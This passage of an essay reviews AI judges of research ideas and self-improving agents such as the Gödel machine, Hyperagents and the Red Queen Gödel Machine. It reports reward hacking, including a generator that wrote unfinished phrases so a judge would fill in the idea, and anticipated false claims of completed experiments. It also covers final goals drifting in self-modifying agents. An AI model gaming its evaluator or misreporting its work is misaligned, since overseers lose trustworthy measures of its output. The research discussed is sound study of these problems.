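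Gong and colleagues limit their conclusion to the reasoning set-up they tested. They also warn that journal tier is a proxy for quality, and that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant theories. The method might not carry over to the natural sciences. Even within the social sciences, the GPT-4.1 version trained on management averaged 37.9 per cent in the other seven fields, compared with 55.0 per cent in its own.

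### Experimental results

Training relies less on experts' opinions if the labels are experimental results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods to predict which of the two won on more benchmarks, and combined it with a program that searches for relevant earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, accuracy rose from about 52 per cent before training to 77 per cent. On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, the system got 29 right (64.4 per cent), while the experts' majority vote got 22 right (48.9 per cent).

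The system also picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs of unpublished ideas from the Stanford project on prompting. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out luck.

The same 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent, so the records were not enough by themselves. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger general reasoning and from knowing more recent research.

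*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1 per cent accuracy after direct training, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without training on the task. On leaderboards outside language research, such as those for predicting molecular properties, the best trained version reached 49.1 per cent, no better than making one random guess per pair.

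In this study, reasoning lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of pair but raised it on the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, where the best reasoning version scored 67.5 per cent, against 63.4 per cent for direct training. However, that version's explanations often became superficial. For example, it would pick an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date, so its accuracy is not evidence that the reasons it wrote were the ones that mattered.

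A model can also use records without further training, by reading them before it answers. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups, all on changes to how AI models learn or run. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from changes it had not seen. Giving it records from the same set-up raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77. On a different group of tests, records only from other set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

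Past results are most useful to a judge that understands why they might not apply. A simple statistical method that looked up the most similar past experiments scored only 0.36 when the records came from other set-ups. In one case, a proposed change involved Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters. The method predicted an improvement because most of the similar changes had helped in other set-ups. But this set-up already used Muon, and the change made the result worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly how much worse it would be, without seeing any records.

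### A fixed objective that nobody wrote

Developers usually freeze a judge's parameters after training, so it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. A search that scores candidates with that judge is optimising a fixed objective, just as it would be if it timed them with a stopwatch.

Unlike the stopwatch, the judge can consider more than time. If the company's records include customers who left because their files had become too large, a judge trained on them might approve version C, even though no one specified file size as a criterion. So a fixed objective can reward an improvement that its makers did not have in mind. For this to happen, the judge needs enough knowledge of the world and training examples that reflect the right reasons.

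However, a frozen judge would score an idea as highly the hundredth time it was proposed as the first. Developers can correct this by including the current literature in the judge's input, so that the score becomes *J*(*x*, *L*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *x* is the idea and *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is what people have published by time *t*. As with the formulas for interest, the rule then stays the same, but an idea's score can change as the literature grows.

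Changing the input does not help when the field's standards rise. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The older model also had fewer training records, which may explain some of the difference. But it rated about 50 per cent too many pitches "exceptional", which is consistent with top journals having become harder to get into. Gong and colleagues conclude that such judges need regular retraining. A retrained judge would take its new standard from editors' latest decisions, so it would follow changes in the field without having contributed to them.

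### Training a generator to please the judge

A judge that can score ideas can also help train a model to produce them. Tong and colleagues had a generator write a group of ideas for each of 4,000 papers, and used a smaller citation judge to compare every pair of ideas within a group. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models chose the trained generator's ideas over the original's 81.5 per cent of the time.

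Most of that gain did not depend on citations. When the researchers replaced the citation-trained judge with the same model before that training, the resulting generator still won 73.0 per cent of comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the language models that chose the winners may just favour the same kinds of ideas.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a shared taste. They trained separate judges on ratings from two doctoral researchers and three language models. The judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas Gemini 3.7 Flash would rate higher 91 per cent of the time. For the two researchers, its accuracy was 54 and 46 per cent.

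Gu and colleagues then used each frozen judge to train a generator for the person or model it imitated. They expected reward hacking in the form of polished prose, repackaged literature and false claims of completed experiments. A separate model therefore rewrote every idea in neutral language before the judge saw it, and another deducted points for faults such as repeating or misrepresenting earlier work. The two researchers whose taste the judges had copied preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence of improvement is modest. But asking these researchers was the right check, because the generators could not train against them directly.

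Some ways of gaming a judge are hard to anticipate. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), the judge was a language model that could see the research question and the abstract of a real paper that answered it. The generator learned to write unfinished phrases instead of ideas, because the judge would fill in the missing idea from the abstract while reasoning about its verdict. The researchers had to revise the judge's instructions repeatedly and have several agents deliberate.

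Real experiments are harder to exploit in this way, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes training a generator on their results. However, each reward then requires running an experiment, which a trained judge is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would such a judge reject a revolution?

A judge trained on what a field has cited, published or found to work may learn only what the field already believes. It would then underrate work that later overturns those beliefs, which is where good judgement is most valuable.

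Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found some support for this worry. They compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the work it built on. The index had a correlation of −0.09 with human reviewers' scores and −0.21 with scores from the language model gpt-oss-120b. The model's scores correlated more strongly with citations after five years than the human scores did, at 0.21 against 0.14. A judge can therefore predict citations better than human reviewers while being worse at favouring disruptive work. The correlations are weak, though, and Akella and colleagues had not trained the models on publication records.

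Journal tiers could pass on a similar bias, since reviewers in the grant competition gave the most unusual proposals low scores. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) treats the difficulty of recognising exploratory work as a problem that human and automated evaluation share. On this view, replacing reviewers with a model that imitates them would neither create nor solve the problem.

Experimental results are the most promising label for teaching a system more than experts already believe. The system built by Wen and colleagues did better than the majority of experts, so it cannot have learned only what those experts believed. Mathematical complexity also misled the system less often than it misled the experts.

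But the field had already accepted the benchmarks used to pick the winners. A judge trained on those benchmarks could learn to spot a surprising way of scoring well, like the faster sorting program B. Nothing in its training would lead it to favour C, which is valuable because it shows that the benchmark leaves something out.

Forecasts of experiments also tend to understate the largest successes. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to predict the effects of 269 changes without seeing any records of past experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

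This may not be a bias against big ideas, because a forecaster who can't tell which of ten promising changes will be the great success should predict a moderate gain for all of them. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that much information would have predicted a gain of only about 1.0. Still, a laboratory that always ran the experiment with the highest predicted gain would tend to pass over changes with a small chance of a very large gain. If it wanted breakthroughs, it would have to ask the judge how likely each change was to produce one.

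High average accuracy doesn't refute the objection, because work that overturns a field is rare. Suppose one pair in a hundred contains such work, and a judge gets all of those pairs wrong and 84 per cent of the others right. Its overall accuracy would be 83.2 per cent, about the same as the citation judge's score on papers from 2025.

A proper test would have to look for these cases. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) defines disruptive work as work that makes other researchers abandon their earlier directions and build in a new one, and distinguishes this from quality, novelty and citation counts. Researchers could use this definition to collect ideas that later proved disruptive, including some that reviewers first rejected, and pair each with an equally unusual idea from the same time that failed. Without the failures, a judge that favoured anything unusual would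 pass the test.

The training data for the judge, and for its underlying language model, would have to end before any of the outcomes were known. Otherwise the judge might remember which idea won. If a judge trained this way picked the successful idea clearly more often than chance, and more often than reviewers had at the time, it would have learned something besides consensus. It would take around 200 pairs to distinguish a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time from random guessing, and that many may be hard to find because failed ideas often leave no record.

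A laboratory could collect better evidence by running a random tenth of the ideas its judge rejects. Otherwise, its records would contain results only for ideas the judge had approved, and the next judge would learn from those results.

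## Can a system revise its own standard of improvement?

A judge retrained on editors' latest decisions gets its new standard from people. If a system changes its standard on its own, something has to decide whether the new standard is better. The earliest rigorous proposal was to require a proof that it is.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. It contains axioms, written by its designers, that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the resources each operation uses and how the environment might behave. The axioms also define a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

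1. The problem solver gets on with its task while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs, giving more time to the ones it rates as more probable. Each can propose a rewrite and derive theorems about it.
3. A checking routine looks for one particular kind of theorem, which states that switching to the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
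4. If it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the code is left alone, the searcher keeps searching, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. It also has to account for how the rewrite will affect later rewrites.

The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. For example, it might adopt a function that gives the same rankings but takes less time to compute. So the designers' original choice still determines which changes the machine accepts, even after the code that expressed it has been replaced.

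Changes that save time without affecting results are the easiest to prove useful. Suppose the machine has a billion steps left and would spend half of them in one subroutine. A rewrite that takes 10,000 steps to install and makes the subroutine twice as fast frees about 250 million steps. The machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility.

Most useful changes are harder to prove beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some good rewrites have no proof. Others have proofs that the machine would not find in its lifetime. To prove that sorting program C is better than A, the machine would also need axioms about how large customers' files will become.

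Such a proof would be only as good as those axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof-based agent has to assume arbitrary probabilities for different environments, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Schmidhuber answers a similar worry by saying that researchers often prove things about uncertain settings from the axioms of probability. He also says that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But people adopt unproved changes all the time, by trying them and seeing what happens.

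### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

A program faces a further obstacle in handing over to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Suppose program M1 must decide whether to activate M2, which acts only after proving that an action is safe. M1 could justify activating M2 by showing that whatever M2 proves is true, so whatever M2 does will be safe. If both use the same formal system, T, this requires T to prove, for every statement φ about safety, "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

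Löb's theorem shows that a proof system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system therefore can't establish its own reliability on a statement unless it can already prove that statement. If T could prove that it was right about everything, this would include the statement 0 = 1, so T would prove 0 = 1.

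The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T can also prove that it has proved L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then it proves "if T proves L, then φ", which is L.
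4. T has now proved L, so by step 1 it proves φ.

M1 could check each of M2's actions itself, but then it would have to do M2's thinking. It could also choose a successor with a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But each generation would then have to be weaker than the last, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Tiling agents build similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same.

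Several papers propose ways around this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself in this way, and presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

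Alternatively, an agent could give up certainty and estimate how likely a statement is from the arguments it has found so far, revising the estimate when it finds new ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that such an estimator could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* discusses a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that compare expected utilities. Under its assumptions, an agent sees no advantage in modifying itself over leaving later choices to its future self. One assumption is that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real agent does. If the agent's faith in its future choices is slightly wrong, its incentive to modify itself is no larger than the error, but the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

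### Testing instead of proving

Systems that test their rewrites don't need to prove anything about their successors, but they face the endless series of tests that rwallace described in 2009. The Darwin Gödel Machine ends the series after one step by assuming that an agent that is good at the benchmark is also good at rewriting itself.

This assumption can fail even in programming. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. They build on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent P has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 30 of 100, while agent Q has solved 10 of 20 and its descendants 60 of 100. P is better at the tasks than Q, but P and its descendants have together solved 35 per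 cent, compared with 58 per cent for Q and its descendants, so the system is more likely to build on Q.

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm also judged changes by what came after them. It periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward over the learner's life so far. Both methods use only the descendants or rewards that already exist, so neither has to wait for the series to end, though their judgement of a change may later be revised.

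A change may also raise the current score but make later learning worse. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, argue that self-modifications that increase utility can erode the conditions an agent needs to learn reliably.

### An improver that can edit itself

Outside programming, skill at a task is much less closely linked to skill at self-improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that an agent can get better at writing poems without getting better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure, which people wrote for coding tasks, to choose what each agent should improve next.

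A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which proposes changes, including changes to itself, in one editable program. If the meta-agent's way of diagnosing failures is poor, it can rewrite that too.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks besides coding. In one, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs of each system:

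| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the gain. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and an agent that accepted every paper would be right about half the time. An existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a better comparison. The difference between hyperagents and the version that people adapted by hand could be due to chance, but hyperagents did not need the manual work. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, where the original assumption holds, hyperagents scored 26.7 per cent, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7.

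Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta-agents had learned something general. They gave hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta-agents fixed and let each one produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The best of these scored 0.630, compared with zero when the original meta-agent did the same job. Transferring only the meta-agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The hyperagents therefore carried over mostly skill at making improvements.

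That skill seems to have given experienced hyperagents an early advantage more than a higher final score. When the meta-agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance.

The meta-agents added useful features to their own code, such as records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong. One detected that its reviewer was accepting 99 per cent of papers and corrected this, which raised accuracy from 49 to 63 per cent.

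None of this changed what counted as an improvement. The evaluator, the tasks and the underlying language model stayed fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed, except in one side experiment where agents could rewrite it. Those agents averaged 0.491 across the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

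### Replacing the evaluator during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluator change. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Iacob and colleagues paired agents that write research papers with agents that review them, provers with graders, and coders with code reviewers. The paper-writing version works like this:

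1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges all the writers' papers until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, a meta-agent edits the shared code, producing new writers and new reviewers. The new reviewers are tested on an anchor of 100 real papers, half accepted by a conference and half rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. A challenger takes over only if it scores strictly higher.
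4. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and ranks the agents again.

Freezing the reviewer gives the writers a stable target. If the reviewer could change, a writer's score might rise because the reviewer had become more lenient rather than because the writing had improved, and the search would treat both the same way.

The comparison at the checkpoint allows for luck. If a reviewer gets *S* anchor papers right and *F* wrong, its score is the fifth percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), roughly the accuracy it is 95 per cent likely to exceed. A reviewer with 80 right answers out of 100 scores about 0.73, while one with nine out of ten scores only about 0.64, so it would not take over yet.

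Deleting old scores matters because a writer that scored well under a lenient reviewer would otherwise keep its high rank under a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.90. The system keeps the papers, so a new reviewer can rescore them when the search returns to their writers.

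This rescoring would take a great deal of computation if the reviewer could change at any time, so each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before. Over a run of 12,288 evaluations, rescoring everything at every checkpoint would take fewer than 25,000 extra evaluations, compared with about 75 million for rescoring after every evaluation.

The anchor is a fixed objective for reviewers, just as a stopwatch is for sorting programs. If the system compared reviewers on all 100 anchor papers, each new reviewer would have to get at least one more paper right than the reviewer it replaced, so there could be at most 100 replacements. Once a reviewer got all 100 right, no other reviewer could beat it on the anchor, even one with better judgement in other ways.

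### Papers, proofs and code

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and kept its evaluators fixed. Each system's writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them. The two searches had used similar numbers of tokens, 42.5 million for the fixed-evaluator system and 44.6 million for Iacob and colleagues' system.

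| Reviewer | Accepted from fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the company Sakana | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the original Hyperagents | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen system | 10% | 29% |
| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% |

A search with about five times as many tokens raised the mean only to 40.5 per cent. The Red Queen writer may have had an advantage with the reviewer from its own system, but leaving that reviewer out still gives 42 per cent against 26. The larger doubt is whether the papers were better at all, because no person reviewed them and the AI reviewers disagreed widely about the same papers, with one accepting 64 per cent and another 1 per cent.

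In a separate test with a smaller language model, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end of the search, so its verdicts no longer distinguished good changes from bad ones. It was correct on 78 per cent of the anchor papers, while the full system's reviewer was correct on 95 per cent of those it had judged.

The results for proofs were mixed. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems out of seven:

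| Prover | Search tokens | Mean score | At least 6 marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by people | none | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best all-round agent | 37.9 million | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best prover | 88.0 million | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The best Red Queen prover had the highest mean score, but the human-built prover produced more complete proofs. One of the graders had developed alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover's mean falls to 4.03, just below the human-built prover's 4.08. The standard errors are about 0.4, so all of these differences are small.

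In programming, tests already scored the code, and the code reviewer added a second opinion. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1 per cent of the 28 test tasks and the fixed-evaluator coder solved 75.0 per cent, a difference of only two tasks. It isn't clear how much the reviewers contributed, because every reviewer used before the best coder appeared had accepted nearly every patch, whether or not it worked. The last reviewer was much better at spotting failures, but it took over after the system had found its best coder. Most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, and those changes may have produced the earlier gain.

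### What the anchor leaves out

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the system that the anchor keeps the evaluation from drifting but also "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". A reviewer that recognised an important paper the conference had wrongly rejected would lose a point. With customers' past choices as the anchor, an evaluator of sorting programs could learn to value version C only if some of those choices had depended on file size.

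The researchers address this limit by adding other objectives to the anchor. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. In the Red Queen system, when a reviewer was replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted became test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. This credit made up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the rest came from the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of each kind of paper. Its accuracy on separate human-written papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier Red Queen reviewer and 88 per cent for the fixed-evaluator one.

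The system did change its standard, since it chose a reviewer that was less accurate by the original measure. But people had decided that leniency towards AI papers was a fault and written the rule that penalised it. The rule also treats every AI paper that the old reviewer accepted as one that deserved rejection. If some of those papers were good, the rule trains the next reviewer to reject good work. Equal acceptance rates are also desirable only if the two groups of papers are about equally good.

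### Who judges the new standard?

Suppose the sorting company stops judging programs by their speed on a test file and starts judging them by how many customers renew their contracts. The change is arbitrary unless the company has a reason to think renewals are a better measure. Any such reason relies on a further standard, and one can ask what justifies that standard. The same question arises however many standards the company adds.

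One way to stop the regress is to keep the top standard fixed, as the Gödel machine does with its original utility function and the Red Queen system with its anchor. This makes drift easier to detect, but no later revision can correct a mistake in that standard. A broad standard is less restrictive. "Keep customers for five years" allows many more changes of test than "sort this file quickly", but it takes five years to measure directly and a lot of knowledge to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that every system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, and they hope to move that boundary outwards.

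A system could also use several standards, none of them final, and revise any of them in light of the others, though never all at once. The company might use a speed test, crash reports and engineers' reviews. If the test ranks a program first while the other two rank it last, the company has a reason to change the test. A year later, the new test and the crash reports might reveal a bias in the engineers' reviews.

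This arrangement can fail when standards agree because they share a mistake, as AI judges do when they favour the same kinds of ideas. The result can also depend on which standard the company revises first. An anchor protects against shared mistakes only if it comes from a different source from the standards.

Competition can also select among standards without anyone comparing them. If ten companies judge their software in ten different ways, some will lose their customers and close, and the surviving standards will tend to be ones that work, even if nobody knows why. But this process is slow and wasteful, and it favours whatever helps a company survive. A company that traps customers with an incompatible file format might outlast one with a better program.

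The regress applies to people too. Few people could state a final standard from which all their other standards follow, yet people do change their minds about what is good, sometimes for reasons that others accept. So the regress is a poor argument that people and machines differ.

### Changing taste without instructions

Jennings (2010) approached the question through art in *Developing Creativity*. People often dismiss creative software as an extension of its programmer's creativity, so Jennings proposed a test called creative autonomy. To pass, a system must be able to evaluate a work without asking anyone else's opinion, and it must change its standards without being told explicitly when or how. Neither its evaluations nor its changes of standard may be purely random.

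The Red Queen system meets the first condition between checkpoints, when its frozen reviewer judges papers by itself. It meets the second less clearly, because its designers chose when reviewers can change and which measure determines the change. A program that changed its standard at random would fail the third.

Jennings thought a system was more likely to become autonomous among other creators and critics than in isolation from people, because their opinions would give it reasons to reconsider its own. People develop their tastes in much the same way, and we usually still consider those tastes their own. This is a version of mutual correction in which the correction comes from a community.

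A programmer would still have to write the rule for how the system responds to critics. Jennings's conditions allow this, as long as the rule doesn't dictate particular changes to the system's standard. But they don't require the new standard to be better than the old one. A fully autonomous system could develop worse taste, for example by coming to agree with whichever critics it met most often.

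### Can a rational agent change its final goal?

According to a well-known argument, a rational agent would never choose to change its final goal, the one it pursues all its other goals to achieve. If a machine's only final goal is to sort as many files as possible, giving up that goal would lead to fewer sorted files, so the change would be a mistake by the machine's present standard. The Gödel machine has this reasoning built in, since it accepts a new utility function only if the switch scores better under the old one.

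In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) challenges what he describes as the predominant view in work on the long-term risks of AI, that an agent cannot rationally change its final goal. He argues that this view rests on the questionable assumption that a goal is separate from the agent's understanding of the world. An agent with general intelligence has to understand its goal using its own concepts, and those concepts can change as it learns, so it may come to modify the goal as well.

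A person whose final goal is to obey a god might stop believing that the god exists. They could then no longer use that goal to decide what to do, because their understanding had changed, not because they had calculated that giving up obedience was the best way to obey.

A defender of the usual view can reply that this isn't a rational choice to change a final goal. Perhaps the person had a deeper goal, such as living a good life, and obedience was only a means to it. Or an agent could translate its goal into the nearest equivalent in its new understanding, and use the old goal to judge which translation is best.

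That reply works only when the old goal gives a reason to prefer one translation. Suppose an agent's goal is to preserve as many species as possible, and it learns that biologists define species in several incompatible ways. One definition groups animals by whether they can breed together, another groups them by ancestry, and the resulting counts differ. The original goal didn't distinguish between these definitions, so it can't determine which count to maximise. The choice has to depend on something else, such as the agent's other values, the people it works with or an arbitrary rule.

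The usual argument is sound for an agent whose utility function already ranks every outcome it could ever describe. Totschnig's objection applies to agents whose goals depend on concepts they are still learning. If Totschnig is right, the designers of such an agent can't assume its final goal will stay as they wrote it, even if nobody tampers with it and the agent reasons without error.

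## Does judging novelty require general understanding?

An agent that is still learning the concepts in its own goal, like the one Totschnig describes, has to understand a good deal about the world. Some philosophers and scientists think anything that can recognise a good new idea needs that kind of understanding too. Others think a broad enough search could recognise one without it, or point out that natural selection has kept useful novelties for billions of years without understanding them.

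### Explanations that nobody can specify

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), starts from how people create explanations, meaning accounts of why something happens or what an action is for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To think is to create new explanations.
2. People create them by guessing and then criticising their guesses. No test can establish in advance which explanations are true, or even probably true.
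3. The aims and standards that guide this criticism are ideas too, so people revise them as they go.
4. A program trained to meet a testable objective cannot revise that objective.
5. Such a program is therefore not thinking, however well it meets the objective.

Deutsch contrasts a person with a chess engine. He writes that since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved these engines by restricting them ever more narrowly to lines of play likely to end in checkmate. A person can choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent a new game or refuse to play. In an earlier essay, *Creative blocks*, he argued that the laws of physics imply that AI must be possible, but that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains the way programmers specify everything else a program does.

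Most philosophers of science would agree that no test can prove a theory true. Deutsch's conclusion requires the stronger claim that no fixed objective could lead a search to good explanations. That claim doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can foresee the explanation. Nobody foresaw the code at the centre of the Unique Games proof, but a proof checker with fixed rules accepted it.

Deutsch could reply that a proof checker doesn't assess explanations, and that an objective that did assess them would be much harder to write. Rewarding accurate predictions, for example, would not be enough, because a table of planetary positions calculated from Kepler's laws explains nothing, yet predicts as well as the laws do for the nights it covers.

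A more serious difficulty comes from Deutsch's own account of how people came to think. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved because copying useful skills, such as making fire, gave them an advantage. Copying a complicated new skill means guessing what each action is for, so good copiers had to be able to create explanations. For hundreds of thousands of years, they hardly used this ability to invent anything. On this account, natural selection favoured copying and produced minds that could do far more. A fixed objective might therefore lead to general understanding, if doing well on it requires understanding. Deutsch objects that repeating this process in a simulation would cause vast suffering and might produce a culture that never changes, but he does not call it impossible.

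Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Deutsch distinguishes copying with understanding from "aping", or copying without it, which he thinks works only for fairly simple behaviour. Language models can now write text too complex to be easily described as aping, though they have had far more examples to copy than any child.

Language models are not much like Deutsch's chess engine either. They can suggest a new game or choose an interesting move over a winning one, but usually because somebody asked them to. Deutsch has since put more weight on this point. Responding to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed for a future model, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks we know that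 people are general intelligences by telling their story. A language model's account of itself would be weak evidence, since models can write reasons that have little to do with their choices. A record of the problems it had taken up and dropped without instructions would be better evidence.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar criterion for people and machines: the solver must produce or revise its own view of what matters, rather than optimise one that somebody gave it. Systems that automate research don't meet this criterion, because they rank hypotheses within a goal they are given. Much human research wouldn't either, because a funder or supervisor chose the goal.

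The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to *Creative blocks* in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet* (2012). Goertzel agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, was possible, but denied that it required a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed its absence on weak computers, a lack of funding and the difficulty of making many different components work closely together.

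Goertzel seems to have been right that a lack of computing power and money was delaying progress. With much more of both, developers built systems that prove famous conjectures, mainly by training large networks on fixed objectives rather than joining many components as he recommended. Deutsch had expected that programmers would have to give up testable objectives to build a thinking program. He can still deny that these systems think, and Goertzel's reply doesn't settle that question because it concerns the causes of the delay.

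### Categories that may be wrong

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, was more concerned with the categories that people use to describe a task. He called most of what AI does "reckoning", meaning the manipulation of representations by a system that does not understand what they represent. He contrasted this with judgement. The argument that he gave in 2019, in Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, can be set out like this:

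1. The world does not come already divided into objects and properties. People divide it up partly according to their interests and projects.
2. No single way of dividing it up works for every situation.
3. Good judgement therefore includes noticing when one's categories do not fit, and replacing them.
4. This requires treating the world as the authority over one's description of it, and caring whether the description is right.
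5. Reckoning systems do neither, so they lack judgement.

Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the first premise with a group of islands, whose number depends on how small an outcrop can be and still count as an island. The article illustrates the later premises with a cup of coffee that seems to jump two inches into the air. Smith would not believe it had jumped. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, and if no such explanation worked, he might conclude that his way of describing the situation was wrong.

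The sorting company has a problem of this kind. Its stopwatch correctly measures version C's time as twelve seconds, but it is a mistake to treat "sorting" as sorting a one-gigabyte file. An evaluator that assumes this definition cannot discover that C does a more useful job.

Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes another example from the book. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer acts, so the file goes to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick from the description "whatever is in the slot".

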